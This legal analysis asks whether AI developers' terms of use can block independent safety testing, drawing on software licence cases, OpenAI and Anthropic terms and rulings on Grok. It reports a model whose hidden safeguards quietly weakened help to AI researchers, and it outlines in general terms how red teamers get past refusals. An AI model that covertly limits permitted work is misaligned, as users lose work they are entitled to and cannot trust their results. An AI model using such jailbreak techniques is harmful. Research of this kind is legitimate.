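# Can AI developers forbid independent safety testing through their terms of use? Software licence bans on reverse engineering and benchmarking, and the UCITA rules

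## What licence restrictions are and which AI tests they touch

A software licence is a permission to use a program on stated terms. Many standard licences for commercial software forbid users to reverse engineer the program, which means studying the finished product to learn how it works, and some forbid them to publish the results of performance tests. AI developers now put similar clauses in the terms that people accept before using a model. Read literally, these clauses can cover third-party safety testing, in which people who do not work for the developer examine a model for dangerous or faulty behaviour. Whether a developer could enforce them against an unwelcome tester depends mainly on contract and copyright law, and most of the relevant court decisions come from American disputes over ordinary software.

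### Why sellers license programs

Someone who buys a printed book owns that copy and may resell it, a rule US lawyers call the first-sale doctrine. It dates from a 1908 Supreme Court case about a book printed with a notice that any retailer who sold it for less than a dollar infringed the copyright. The Court held that the notice did not make such sales infringement, and observed that the publisher had not relied on a contract or licence agreement. Software sellers do rely on a licence agreement, under which they keep title to the copy and grant the customer only permission to use it.

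*Vernor v. Autodesk, Inc.* (2010), decided by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, shows what a seller gains by licensing software instead of selling it. Autodesk sold a business customer upgrades of its drafting program, AutoCAD, for $495 each, compared with $3,750 for a new licence. The terms required the customer to destroy its old copies, but it sold some of them to Timothy Vernor, who offered them on eBay. The court held that a software user is a licensee, not an owner, where the copyright owner specifies that it is granting a licence, significantly restricts transfer, and imposes notable restrictions on use. Autodesk's terms met all three requirements, so Vernor could not invoke the first-sale doctrine. The restrictions that counted against him included a ban on acts to "modify, translate, reverse-engineer, decompile, or disassemble" the program.

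Autodesk and its allies argued that licensing allows cheaper versions for students, spreads costs over more buyers and reduces piracy. eBay and the American Library Association answered that licensing threatens second-hand markets and library collections. The judges called the arguments on both sides serious and left any change in the law to Congress.

### Breaking a contract and infringing a copyright

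Breaking a licence term does not necessarily infringe copyright. Copyright gives its owner a short list of exclusive rights, such as copying, distributing and adapting the work, which the owner can enforce against anyone. A contract can forbid far more kinds of conduct, but it generally binds only the people who agreed to it.

In *MDY Industries v. Blizzard Entertainment* (2010), the Ninth Circuit borrowed an illustration from another court. A publisher lets a customer make one copy of a book, and the customer agrees not to read the last ten pages. A customer who makes a hundred copies infringes the copyright, but one who makes a single copy and reads to the end only breaks a promise, because reading is not an exclusive right of the copyright owner.

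The case itself concerned Glider, a program that played the online game World of Warcraft while its user was away. Players had accepted terms that banned such bots. The court held that Glider's users broke their contracts without infringing, since the bot neither copied nor altered the game's software. Otherwise, the judges reasoned, a software company could turn any conduct it disliked into infringement by making the licence conditional on abstaining from it. (Glider's maker still lost on a separate claim, under the federal statute against tools that circumvent access controls.)

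Whether a tester has breached a contract or infringed copyright affects how much money a developer can threaten to sue for. As the Ninth Circuit noted, contract damages are generally limited to the loss the breach caused, whereas a copyright owner can seek the infringer's profits or statutory damages of up to $150,000 per work. A tester who puts questions to a model on someone else's computer seems more likely to be breaching a contract than infringing copyright, because the tester is using the model without copying it.

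### How users accept standard terms

A mass-market licence is one that a seller offers to the public on standard terms, without negotiation. Sellers obtain the buyer's agreement, or at least claim to have it, in several ways.

A shrink-wrap licence comes packed with the product. In a typical example from Einhorn's *Shrink-Wrap Licenses* (1998), a notice on the package states that opening it signifies full consent, and that a buyer who disagrees may return it within seven days for a refund. The Ninth Circuit described the online forms in *Chabolla v. ClassPass, Inc* (2025), a dispute over a fitness subscription. With a click-through licence, or clickwrap, the site presents its terms and the user ticks a box or clicks a button to agree. With browsewrap, the site posts terms and treats use of the site as acceptance. Sign-in-wrap lies between the two. A notice beside a sign-up or log-in button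 links to the terms and states that continuing means accepting them, but the user doesn't have to open the link.

The definitions of these labels are not settled. The legal commentary *The Ninth Circuit Has a Lot to Say About Online Contract Formation* (2025) points out that the judges used different definitions from those in one of the same court's earlier decisions, and recommends abandoning the labels altogether. Besides the label, courts consider whether the user had reasonable notice of the terms and clearly agreed to them. Uncertainty over standard licences was one reason for the Uniform Computer Information Transactions Act (UCITA), a 1999 model statute that only Virginia and Maryland enacted.

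### What the two clauses protect

Sellers ban reverse engineering to protect a program's method, which copyright doesn't cover. They usually ship the program as object code, which a computer runs, and keep back the source code, which programmers write and read. Einhorn explains that copyright protects the particular sequence of code but not the algorithm behind it. A competitor could therefore decompile or disassemble the object code into a more readable form, work out the method, and write a different program that does the same job without infringing. Most shrink-wrap licences forbid such reverse engineering. The ban helps the seller keep its method a trade secret, which is information whose value depends on competitors not having it.

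A licence term that forbids customers to publish benchmarks is known as a DeWitt clause, after David DeWitt, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin. In the early 1980s he and his colleagues ran a common set of queries on several databases and published the results with the products' names. Oracle's database proved very slow. *DB Test Pioneer Makes History* (Dyck, 2002) reports DeWitt's recollection that Oracle's chief executive, Larry Ellison, telephoned the head of his department and demanded his dismissal. In *The Wisconsin Benchmark*, DeWitt gives a milder account, in which an unnamed chief executive repeatedly complained that the researchers had not represented his product fairly. Sellers soon began to forbid customers to publish such results.

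Sellers still mainly argue that these clauses keep comparisons fair. A tester can set a product up badly or choose tasks that suit a rival, and requiring consent lets the seller catch the error before buyers see it. The argument has some merit. DeWitt concedes that his benchmark imitated a single user and so missed features that real applications need. But he also credits the published comparisons with forcing sellers to improve, until the large differences of 1983 gradually disappeared. Requiring consent also lets sellers block accurate results. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, objected that these clauses hinder independent reviewers and leave consumers with less accurate information (EFF, 2005).

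*That time Oracle tried to have a professor fired for benchmarking* reports that Oracle and Microsoft required prior consent to publish benchmark results, while IBM allowed publication on conditions. Such restrictions have also spread to cloud services. Dicken writes in *Transparency in benchmarking* that many cloud vendors restrict comparative tests, and that his own company, PlanetScale, once did too.

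### Delivered copies, hosted models and open weights

Most of the older cases involve a copy of a program delivered to the customer's own machine. Only one of the two main ways AI models reach users resembles this.

An AI model's weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Henderson and Lemley (2025), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, call a model "open-weight" if its creator releases its weights to the public. Anyone with suitable equipment can then run the model and change it. A hosted model stays on computers that the developer or a cloud provider controls. Users send it prompts and receive its answers through an app or a programming interface, but don't get a copy of the model.

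| | Delivered program | Hosted model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the user holds | A copy of the object code | An account and the model's answers | A copy of the weights |
| What a tester can study | The code and its behaviour | The behaviour, from outside | The weights and the behaviour |
| What the seller can do without a court | Withhold activation codes or updates | Close the account | Very little after release |

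Some software falls on both sides of this division. World of Warcraft ran partly on the player's computer and partly on Blizzard's servers, with a licence agreement for the installed program and separate terms of use for the online service. A hosted AI model resembles only the server part.

Running a delivered program copies it into the computer's memory, so a copyright owner can at least allege unauthorised copying. Prompting a hosted model makes no copy of the model on the tester's machine, so that claim is much weaker and the developer has to rely more on the contract. The host of a model can also cut off a tester's access, as Henderson and Lemley observe, while a developer that has released the weights can only watch for misuse and then seek legal recourse.

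### Four kinds of safety test

The simplest test uses a question set. The tester sends a fixed list of prompts, scores each answer by a stated rule and reports a rate, much as DeWitt ran a fixed list of queries on each database. The questions may measure accuracy, bias or willingness to help with something dangerous. Henderson and Lemley report one finding that such a test can produce, which is that models did not refuse requests for medical, financial or legal advice even though their developers' terms restricted that use. A question set requires only ordinary use of the model, so a publication ban is usually the more obvious obstacle.

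Red teaming is a deliberate attempt to provoke harmful output. Developers train models to refuse certain requests, and red teamers look for ways round the refusal. Some try arguments or threats that might persuade a person. Others use a computer to search for a string of text that triggers the harmful answer when added to the request. This work conflicts with any clause against bypassing safeguards. It can also breach the usage policy, the part of a developer's terms that lists forbidden uses and content, because a successful attack produces material that the policy prohibits.

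A tester may instead try to uncover the hidden instructions that steer a chatbot, or the intermediate reasoning that some models generate before they answer, perhaps to check whether the visible answer reflects what produced it. Henderson and Lemley report that in 2024 OpenAI threatened to ban users who tried to trick a model into revealing its hidden reasoning. Of the tests a person can run on a hosted model, probing for this hidden material is the closest to reverse engineering in the usual sense, though the tester still sees only outputs.

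Testers can download and examine a model's weights only if the model is open-weight. They can then measure what happens inside the model as it answers, or alter it and see whether its safeguards survive. Research cited by Henderson and Lemley found that deleting three per cent of a model's weights could remove its safety guardrails. Because the tester copies and modifies the developer's product, a copyright claim is easier to frame than it is for a hosted model, though Henderson and Lemley doubt that copyright protects weights at all.

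A single project can combine several of these methods. For example, a question set may include prompts from earlier red teaming, so the legal analysis may differ from one prompt to the next.

### What a developer would have to establish

A developer that takes a tester to court for breaking its terms has four questions to answer:

1. Is the tester bound? The developer must show that this person or institution agreed to the terms.
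2. Does the clause cover the act? A ban on reverse engineering may or may not extend to asking a model questions, and a rate of harmful answers may or may not be a "benchmark".
3. Is the clause valid? Federal copyright law displaces some contract claims that duplicate it or conflict with it, a rule known as copyright preemption. A court may also refuse to enforce a term on grounds of public policy.
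4. What remedy follows? The developer may want money, an order against publication or an end to the tester's access, and proof of a breach does not guarantee all of them.

A weak answer to any of these questions can defeat the claim or leave it worth little. But a model's host can suspend an account without first proving anything in court.

In a hypothetical case, a university lab opens a paid account with an AI developer and sends 20,000 prompts to a hosted model. It finds harmful answers to 600 of them, or 3 per cent, and publishes that rate with a summary of the work. The developer's terms bar reverse engineering, bypassing safeguards and publishing benchmarks without consent, and the lab has not asked for it.

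Because the lab never possesses the model, the developer's natural claim is breach of contract. Publishing the results is the act most likely to fall within the terms, since a percentage over a large set of prompts resembles a benchmark result. The other two clauses are harder to apply. The lab may have bypassed nothing if every prompt was a plain question, but the developer has a better argument about any prompts built to defeat a refusal, whatever their share of the 20,000. Much also depends on whether the researcher who opened the account ticked a box beside the terms on the sign-up page or merely passed a link to them.

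## What AI developers' terms forbid

The university lab in the earlier example had accepted bans on reverse engineering, on bypassing safeguards and on publishing benchmarks without consent. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, impose the first two bans, but their main terms don't expressly forbid publishing benchmarks without consent. Someone testing their models therefore takes on more contractual risk by sending the prompts than by publishing the score. Google, Microsoft, Meta, xAI and the Chinese and European developers have their own terms, so these two companies' terms don't show how common benchmark bans are across the industry.

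### The documents and their dates

Each company divides its rules between a main contract and policies that the contract incorporates. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), effective 1 January 2026, cover ChatGPT and other services for individuals. Businesses, and developers who use the models through a programming interface (API), accept a separate Services Agreement. This section discusses its May 2025 version. OpenAI may update that agreement by posting a new version, so a tester needs to check which one applies.

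Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) took effect on 8 October 2025 and cover individual users of Claude. They incorporate the company's *Usage Policy* (2026), whose current version took effect on 12 November 2026. The *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), which announced that version, described most of the changes as clarifications of existing rules, with new examples for the longer and more independent work Claude now does.

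| Document and date | Reverse engineering | Automated extraction | Competing models | Bypassing safeguards | Publishing benchmarks | Research exception | Governing law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI consumer terms, 1 January 2026 | Banned where the law allows | Banned | No use of outputs to build them | Banned | No express ban | None stated | California |
| OpenAI business agreement, May 2025 | Banned where the law allows; includes model extraction | Banned unless the service permits it | No use of outputs to build them, with two exceptions | Banned | No express ban | None stated | California; Ireland for customers in the EEA, Switzerland and the UK |
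| Anthropic consumer terms, 8 October 2025 | Banned where the law allows | Banned; scripts need an API key or permission | Banned | Banned | No express ban | None stated | California |
| Anthropic Usage Policy, 12 November 2026 | No clause | No general ban | Training on outputs needs authorisation | Banned without authorisation | No express ban | None for model testing in general | Not stated |

OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use* repeat the main bans for European users of ChatGPT. They prohibit reverse engineering, automated extraction, bypassing safeguards and using outputs to build competing models.

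OpenAI requires private arbitration for most claims, while Anthropic's consumer terms send disputes to the courts of San Francisco. Consumers can opt out of OpenAI's arbitration requirement within 30 days of opening an account, and either side may still ask a court to stop unauthorised use. An arbitrator's decision does not bind later courts and often stays private, so an arbitrator could rule on testing without settling the question for anyone else.

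### Clauses inherited from software

The reverse-engineering bans are close copies of older software clauses. Autodesk forbade its customers to decompile or disassemble AutoCAD, and Anthropic's consumer terms use the same two verbs and also forbid reducing the services to "human-readable form". That phrase suits software delivered as object code, but Claude's users don't receive its code, and its answers are already readable.

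OpenAI's consumer clause fits a hosted model better. It forbids attempts to discover the "underlying components" of the service, such as models, algorithms and systems. Someone who gets a chatbot to reveal its hidden instructions is arguably trying to discover such a component, even though they see only text on a screen.

OpenAI's business agreement also defines reverse engineering to include "model extraction or stealing attacks", which old software licences had no reason to mention. In these attacks, someone sends a model many queries and uses the answers to reconstruct or imitate it. A safety tester also sends many queries but uses the answers to calculate a score. The tester could argue that, because the definition specifically mentions extraction, it doesn't cover ordinary questioning. OpenAI could reply that the definition ends with a general phrase covering any other attempt to discover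 underlying components.

In all three contracts, the ban does not apply where the applicable law prohibits such a restriction. The companies have kept this exception from ordinary software licensing, so the same wording may forbid less in one country than in another.

AI developers' terms also restrict scripts that operate a chatbot without a person at the keyboard, much as Blizzard earlier banned bots in World of Warcraft. The consequences are more serious for AI testing, because a test can involve 20,000 prompts, too many for anyone to type by hand.

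The rules on training are a newer kind of restriction. A ban on decompiling protects the seller's own code, whereas a ban on training with outputs restricts what customers do with text the service generated for them, which OpenAI says they own. Developers wrote these clauses with rival companies in mind, but they can also affect a safety lab that wants to automate its scoring. For example, the lab might have people label 2,000 of the 20,000 answers as harmful or harmless, then train a small model on those examples to label the rest.

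OpenAI's business agreement probably allows a testing lab to train a scoring model on outputs from OpenAI's models. It prohibits using outputs to develop only those models that compete with OpenAI's products, and it makes an exception for models that mainly classify data, provided the customer doesn't distribute or sell them. A lab that published its scoring model so that others could check the results would lose the exception and have to argue that the model doesn't compete with OpenAI. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* has no exception for classifiers and requires authorisation before anyone uses outputs to train an AI model.

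### Consumer, business and reseller accounts

Whether an automated test breaks the contract can depend on the kind of account the tester uses. OpenAI's consumer terms forbid users to extract output "automatically or programmatically". Anthropic's consumer terms forbid access by bot or script, unless the user has an API key or explicit permission. A lab that uses a script to run tests through an ordinary chatbot subscription is therefore in breach, whatever its prompts contain.

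Running the same script through the API is normal use, because APIs exist to let programs send requests. OpenAI's business agreement therefore forbids extraction only by means that the services don't permit. It still bars customers from circumventing rate limits, so a lab may not bypass its quota. Anthropic also forbids using several accounts to avoid detection or get round its guardrails, and it bars banned users from returning through a new account or someone else's.

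An institution takes on more responsibility under the business terms than an individual does as a consumer. OpenAI's business customer must not let its users break the restrictions and is responsible for everything done under its account. If a university holds the account, one researcher's jailbreak attempts can put the university in breach. A university with enough bargaining power could have permission for testing written into the order form, which prevails over the standard terms where they conflict.

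Customers who buy Claude through other channels face much the same restrictions. In its terms for schools, Anthropic forbids customers to build a competing product with the service or to "reverse engineer or duplicate" it. The same wording appears in the terms that Anthropic supplies through Carahsoft, a reseller to the US government. According to ConductAtlas, a website that tracks changes in contract terms, Anthropic's general commercial terms, dated 17 June 2025, contain the same clause.

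Anthropic's Usage Policy has the widest reach. It applies to anyone who submits inputs, including customers of cloud providers and authorised resellers, and people who use another company's product built on Claude. Someone testing a bank's customer-service chatbot may count as a "user" without having seen the policy or opened an Anthropic account. Whether a contract can bind such a person is a separate question. A cloud provider may also add its own conditions, including rules on disclosing benchmarks.

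Several of the restrictions also cover helping other people. OpenAI's consumer terms forbid users to assist anyone in reverse engineering, and Anthropic's forbid them to help another person use the services in a prohibited way. The clauses make no exception for replication, a normal part of research, so a lab that released its attack prompts to let others repeat its experiment might face a claim for helping them as well as for its own tests.

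### How rules on harmful content catch red teaming

The first restriction red teamers encounter is the ban on bypassing safeguards. Both of OpenAI's contracts forbid users to bypass "protective measures or safety mitigations". Using a prompt designed to defeat a refusal easily falls under this ban, since the refusal is itself a safety mitigation.

Anthropic's version is more specific. It prohibits intentionally bypassing guardrails without prior authorisation, and its examples include jailbreaking and "instructing the model to produce harmful outputs". Read literally, the second example covers even a plain request, so the ban would apply to many sets of test questions. A tester can reply that the clause still requires an intentional bypass, and that a direct question bypasses nothing because the model can still refuse it. Another passage of the policy gives this reply some support, stating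 that encountering a block does not by itself indicate a violation.

The rules on content can apply to a test even when the tester bypasses no safeguards. Older software licences mainly restricted what customers did to the program. A usage policy also restricts the subjects they may use it for, so it can prohibit a test without mentioning testing.

Some of Anthropic's content rules prohibit requests for certain content as well as the content itself. The rule against promoting or facilitating suicide gives "soliciting methods" as an example. The rule on eating disorders covers requests for methods of purging, and the rule on sexual material covers requests for sex acts. A tester who asks Claude for suicide methods to confirm that it refuses has done what the example describes, even if Claude always refuses.

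A sensible reader would probably not apply the self-harm rule to a test of refusals. The policy lists soliciting only as an example of promoting or facilitating self-harm, and such a test does neither. The policy's stated purpose is also to prevent real-world harm. But Anthropic may limit or end an account on suspicion of a violation alone, and a tester's prompts can look identical to those of someone who is in danger or means harm.

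Other rules depend more on what the model produces. The weapons section forbids using the service to design or synthesise biological and chemical weapons, among other acts. A tester has designed nothing if Claude refuses, but if it supplies a workable method, Anthropic has a much better argument that the tester used its product to develop a weapon. The tester's contractual position therefore gets worse as the flaw becomes more serious, even though outsiders have most reason to look for the most serious flaws.

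A tester can also break one company's policy while testing another company's model. Red teamers often use one model to write attacks on another. Anthropic forbids using its services to circumvent "the guardrails or terms of other platforms or services". A researcher who asked Claude to draft jailbreaks for ChatGPT could therefore breach Anthropic's policy as well as OpenAI's terms.

### The narrow exceptions for research

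None of the documents contains a general exception for safety research. The closest is in Anthropic's section on computer and network systems, which allows security testing on systems that the user owns or has authority to test, or within an authorised bug bounty or disclosure scheme. A company can therefore use Claude to look for weaknesses in its own servers, but it would need Anthropic's permission to attack Claude itself, because Anthropic owns that system. Anthropic also invites some users to apply for adjusted safeguards in cybersecurity and the life sciences, and may agree different restrictions with certain government customers.

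The November 2026 policy added a rule against "sustained and needless" cruelty towards Anthropic's models. The rule could worry red teamers, who sometimes threaten a model or pressure it over many turns to see whether it gives way. Tech Times UK's *Anthropic Says You Can't Be Cruel to Claude Anymore* (2026) and EconoTimes' *Anthropic to Prohibit Sustained, Needless Abuse of AI Models Nov. 12* (2026) both reported that, according to the company's announcement, the rule does not cover testing for research purposes.

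The policy itself doesn't repeat that exclusion, though a test with a stated purpose is hard to call needless. The exclusion also applies only to the cruelty rule, so a researcher who threatens Claude to see whether it will reveal dangerous information may comply with that rule but still need Anthropic's authorisation for the jailbreak.

Some developers' terms require or encourage users to examine what the models produce. OpenAI tells consumers that they must evaluate output for accuracy before using or sharing it, and makes its business customers solely responsible for judging whether output suits their purpose. Anthropic asks people who find inaccurate, biased or harmful outputs to report them by email or through the product. These passages help someone who tests a model's accuracy with a set of questions, because the developer has asked for much the same work. They are of little help to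 someone who tests jailbreaks, and a request for private reports is not consent to publish.

### Limits on publishing without a benchmark clause

These documents contain no DeWitt clause, but publishing can still carry legal risk because OpenAI's contracts incorporate a separate Sharing and Publication Policy. Some of the general terms could also cause difficulty.

Anthropic's consumer terms forbid conduct that the company reasonably believes exposes it to detriment of any type, "including reputational harms". A report that Claude gives dangerous answers could harm Anthropic's reputation. The tester's best reply is that the clause restricts ways of accessing or using the service, and the report is published later and elsewhere. Anthropic would have to argue that the use and the report were a single course of conduct. If a court agreed, the clause would be broader than a benchmark ban, because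 it would cover reports of a single embarrassing answer as well as benchmark scores.

Under the "No Publicity" section of OpenAI's business agreement, neither party may, without written permission, put the other's name or logo on its websites, media or marketing materials, or make public statements about their relationship. The heading and the equal restriction on both sides suggest that the rule concerns advertising the business relationship. Read literally, it would also prohibit a lab from naming OpenAI in a report on the lab's own website, but it would then stop every business customer from mentioning OpenAI on its website too, which can hardly be the intention. The clause might strengthen a threatening letter, but it would be a weak basis for a claim over research.

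Anthropic's consumer terms have a narrower rule on the use of its name. They forbid using it in connection with other products or services, or in ways that imply endorsement or affiliation. A critical report does not normally imply endorsement. The same terms restrict "evaluation purposes" to personal, non-commercial use. In context, this restriction concerns limited trials that Anthropic may offer, so it should affect a professional testing firm only if the firm relies on such a trial.

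The terms on who owns outputs mostly favour testers who want to publish. OpenAI assigns its rights in output to the user whether or not the user complies with its terms, but Anthropic assigns its rights "subject to" compliance. Anthropic might therefore argue that a tester who broke its terms never received the rights in Claude's answers. That argument has limited force, because Anthropic assigns its rights only "if any" exist, so it may have none to withhold, and a report can give the rate of harmful answers without reproducing many of them.

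### Evidence of enforcement and deterrence

The clearest case of a developer objecting to a tester's methods is OpenAI's 2024 warning about hidden reasoning, which Henderson and Lemley report. It shows that a developer may treat probing as a violation and act without going to court. OpenAI could cite two clauses of its current consumer terms in such a warning, the one on underlying components and the one on protective measures. Neither the wording of the terms nor this single case shows how often developers enforce such clauses or how many researchers they discourage.

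Enforcement totals are no more informative about how developers treat researchers. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports 1.45 million banned accounts for July to December 2025, but doesn't separate fraudsters, users in unsupported countries and people running safety tests. At that scale, Anthropic seems unlikely to look into each user's motives. A researcher who sends thousands of harmful prompts without first getting permission has reason to expect trouble, whatever the merits of the research.

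A dispute in June 2026 concerned a limit built into a model, which needed no contract term to take effect. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June with safeguards that reduced its help to people developing frontier language models, for example with training pipelines or chip designs. The News International's *Anthropic explains why Claude Fable 5's safety guardrails were invisible* (2026) reported that users could not see when these limits applied, and that critics including the analysis firm SemiAnalysis called them "secret sabotage". WIRED's *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* described the aim as preventing competitors from using Fable 5 to develop other models, which is also the aim of the competing-model clauses.

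Anthropic apologised on 11 June, two days after the release. It told WIRED that it was changing the safeguards for this kind of work "to make them visible". Dent (2026) reported the reversal the same day in *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work*. In its statement, the company did not promise to remove the limits.

The episode matters to safety testers because a hidden limit can distort their measurements. A lab testing how well Fable 5 could assist AI development would have recorded weaker answers without knowing that Anthropic had weakened them, and might have underestimated the model. If the limit is visible, the lab can at least report that it tested the restricted model. In its November 2026 policy, Anthropic warns users that real-time safeguards may block or limit some outputs, but it doesn't promise to disclose every instance.

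## When a tester is bound by the terms

State contract law decides whether a tester has agreed to these restrictions, even when a federal court hears the case. Older precedents concern customers who opened a product's box, while newer ones concern people who clicked a button near a link to the terms.

### Terms inside the box

In the Third Circuit case *Step-Saver Data Sys., Inc. v. Wyse Tech* (1991), Step-Saver, which sold computer systems, bought 142 copies of an operating program from its publisher, The Software Link. Step-Saver ordered by telephone, and the publisher accepted during the call. The later purchase orders and invoices matched on price, quantity, shipping and payment. Each box then arrived with a printed licence that disclaimed nearly all warranties and treated opening the package as acceptance. The systems malfunctioned, at least twelve customers sued Step-Saver, and Step-Saver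 sued the publisher.

The court held that the disclaimer never became part of the contract. The parties had already made a contract by ordering, shipping and paying, so the licence was only a proposal to add terms. Under the Uniform Commercial Code, the sales law that states have adopted with small variations, such a proposal between merchants does not become part of the contract if it would materially alter it. The publisher argued that its refund offer showed it would rather lose a sale than sell without its terms, but it had kept selling to Step-Saver after Step-Saver twice refused to sign agreements with similar disclaimers. The court also held that sending the same form with every order did not make the disclaimer an agreed term.

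The Seventh Circuit reached the opposite result in *ProCD, Inc. v. Zeidenberg* (1996). ProCD sold discs holding data from more than 3,000 telephone directories, charging about $150 for personal use and more for businesses. Its consumer boxes mentioned an enclosed licence, which allowed only non-commercial use. Matthew Zeidenberg bought the consumer version and resold the listings online. He argued that he had agreed only to what he could read before paying.

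The court replied that a seller could fit a whole contract on a box only by using microscopic type or leaving out more useful information. People also routinely pay first and see the terms later, for example when they buy insurance or airline tickets. ProCD had invited buyers to accept by using the software after a chance to read the licence, and they could return it for a refund if they objected. Zeidenberg kept it and used it. (The court also rejected his separate argument from copyright law.)

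The judges distinguished *Step-Saver* as a contest between two companies' conflicting forms, and said the section of the Code applied there was irrelevant when there was only one form. This is doubtful, because the official comment to that section, which the Third Circuit had quoted, also covers deals where only one party sends a form afterwards. ProCD's stronger point was that its program displayed the licence on screen and would not run until Zeidenberg indicated acceptance. That makes the licence closer to a modern click-through licence than to one on a sealed box.

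A lab that negotiates access with a developer's sales staff and first sees the standard terms on a log-in page could cite *Step-Saver* to argue that the deal was already complete. But the Code's rule covers goods, and access to a hosted model looks more like a service. Outside the Code, older rules that favour whoever sent the last form still have some force. A lab that clicks "I agree" on the log-in page has also given the express consent that the buyer in *Step-Saver* withheld.

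### Notice and agreement on a web page

In *Specht v. Netscape* (2002), the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, held that users did not agree to a licence by clicking "Download" when a reasonable person would not have noticed its terms. The download page for SmartDownload, a free program, mentioned the licence below the button, where visitors had to scroll to see it. Some users later alleged that the program reported their downloads to Netscape. The company invoked the licence to force them into arbitration, but the court refused to compel it.

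The Ninth Circuit developed this idea into a two-part test in *Berman v. Freedom Financial Network* (2022). A user who doesn't actually know of the terms can still be bound if the site gives reasonably conspicuous notice of them and the user then does something that unambiguously shows agreement. The pages in *Berman* failed both parts. The notice was in tiny grey type, with a link that was underlined but not coloured. It stated that the user agreed to the terms, but nothing explained that pressing "Continue" would signify agreement.

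The Ninth Circuit's *Chabolla v. ClassPass* (2025) shows how closely judges now read a page. Katherine Chabolla passed through three screens that linked to ClassPass's terms:

- On the first, the notice sat below a "Sign up with Facebook" button, where someone signing up by email had no reason to look.
- The second stated that "signing up" meant agreement, but its only button read "Continue".
- The third displayed the words "I agree" above a button marked "Redeem now", without connecting the two.

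The majority held that three faulty notices did not together amount to adequate notice. Judge Bybee, dissenting, thought that three notices and three clicks were enough, and warned that the ruling would push websites towards requiring users to tick a box. Seven weeks later the court rejected another company's sign-in-wrap in *Godun v. JustAnswer*. According to Fenwick's *Ninth Circuit Reinforces Stricter Standards for Online User Agreements*, one judge on that panel wrote separately to urge the court to revisit its approach.

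Some later rulings have been less strict. In April 2026 a California federal judge held another ClassPass customer to the company's terms on screens much like Chabolla's. One difference was a heading that read "Sign up". The Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *Remember When the Ninth Circuit Rejected Classpass' TOS Formation* (2026) criticised the ruling for relying on what consumers expect without citing evidence of it. California's own appeal courts, whose view of state law carries particular weight, can also favour the company. LCW's *California Court Enforces Online Arbitration Agreement* describes a decision that held a passenger to the terms in the driverless-taxi company Cruise's app.

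The *Restatement of the Law, Consumer Contracts* (2024) requires less than the Ninth Circuit does. Its publisher, the American Law Institute, is a private body whose summaries of the law often influence judges. Under the Restatement's rule, consumers adopt standard terms by agreeing to the transaction after reasonable notice of the terms and a reasonable chance to read them. They need not separately agree to the terms, and courts review the terms for unfairness afterwards.

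Henderson and Lemley say the Restatement treats merely visiting a site as acceptance, a position they call "rather extreme" and say the courts have not adopted. They seem to overstate the rule, which still requires notice. Lemley also objects to the courts' version. He has argued that a conspicuous link does not create a contract in any traditional sense and permits a great deal of mischief. The dispute matters less to institutional testers, such as university labs, because the Restatement covers only people who buy for personal or household purposes.

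### The rulings on Grok

In 2026, two federal judges in California applied the Ninth Circuit's test to Grok, the chatbot made by xAI. Both found that xAI had failed to bind the user to its terms.

Austin Skaggs sued over the alleged disclosure of his private queries, and xAI tried to move the case to Texas under its terms. PPC Land's *xAI loses Texas venue bid* describes the two screens at issue. The sign-up page had four buttons for different ways to register, followed by a line for people who already had an account, then empty space, and a grey notice with white links at the very bottom. The judge reasoned that a new user would stop at the line about existing accounts because it didn't apply to them. The chat page had the query box near the top and the notice at the bottom, with links that were not underlined.

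xAI did win one point. Skaggs had chosen to open an account and had used it repeatedly for sensitive questions, so he should have expected some terms to apply. That expectation could not make up for a notice he was unlikely to see. In October another judge refused to send a dispute over subscription renewals to arbitration, as reported in Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Force SuperGrok Arbitration* (2026). That plaintiff had opened a free account and later paid $30 for a month of the premium service, but the notice on Grok's sign-up page was again too inconspicuous.

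These cases concerned where users could sue, but the same reasoning would defeat a claim under a usage policy, since a user who never accepted the terms has not accepted any of their restrictions. It would be risky for a tester to rely on this defence, though, because the developer could fix the page before the tester's next log-in. The Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *Grok's TOS Formation Failed* calls the necessary changes "trivially easy".

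Safety researchers are also in a weaker position than most consumers because many of them read the terms. A lab may study them for its lawyers or discuss them in its own paper. Conspicuous notice substitutes for actual knowledge, so a researcher who knew the terms gains little by arguing that they were in faint type. PPC Land reports that courts enforced similar clauses against Eliza Labs and Ashley St. Clair, who conceded that they had seen the terms.

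Henderson and Lemley wrote in 2025 that no model developer had tried to enforce its terms through damages or a court order. xAI has since sued St. Clair in Texas, alleging that she breached its terms by suing the company in New York, according to Law360's *X.AI Says Suit Against Mother Of Musk's Child Should Go On*. The case therefore does not test a restriction on using the model.

### Accounts, resellers and copied weights

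A tester who ticks a box to accept the terms has little room to argue against being bound, because courts routinely enforce click-through terms. Proskauer reports that in February 2026 an Indiana court enforced terms accepted at a Bitcoin cash machine against a customer who had fallen for a scam. Failing to read the terms is no defence if the notice was clear. A group called Feds for Freedom argued this against Instagram's terms and lost, according to the Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *Court Upholds Instagram's TOS*.

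A clause can be unenforceable even if the user ticked a box to accept the terms. In August 2026 the Fourth Circuit considered a rent-payment site that required users to tick such a box. The site's operator could change the terms at any time without telling users, and anyone who visited the site automatically accepted the current version. Applying Maryland law, the court held that the operator's promise to arbitrate was illusory because the operator could escape it at will. A developer that relies on terms it changed after the tester signed up should therefore be ready to show that it gave notice of the change.

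A tester who reaches a model through a cloud provider may have a contract only with that provider. The developer can sue directly if the sign-up process also made the tester accept the developer's terms. It might also sue as a third-party beneficiary, someone who did not sign the contract but was meant to benefit from it. Otherwise, the developer would have to press the provider to act. Anthropic says its Usage Policy covers resellers' customers, but that statement cannot bind a customer who had no notice of the policy.

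A tester who uses a model through another company's app may never agree to the model developer's terms. Henderson and Lemley found a third-party interface to the image generator Stable Diffusion that displayed no terms. Someone who tests the model there, or questions a bank's chatbot without seeing any terms, has not agreed to any. If the app does display terms, they may be only the app maker's, not the model developer's.

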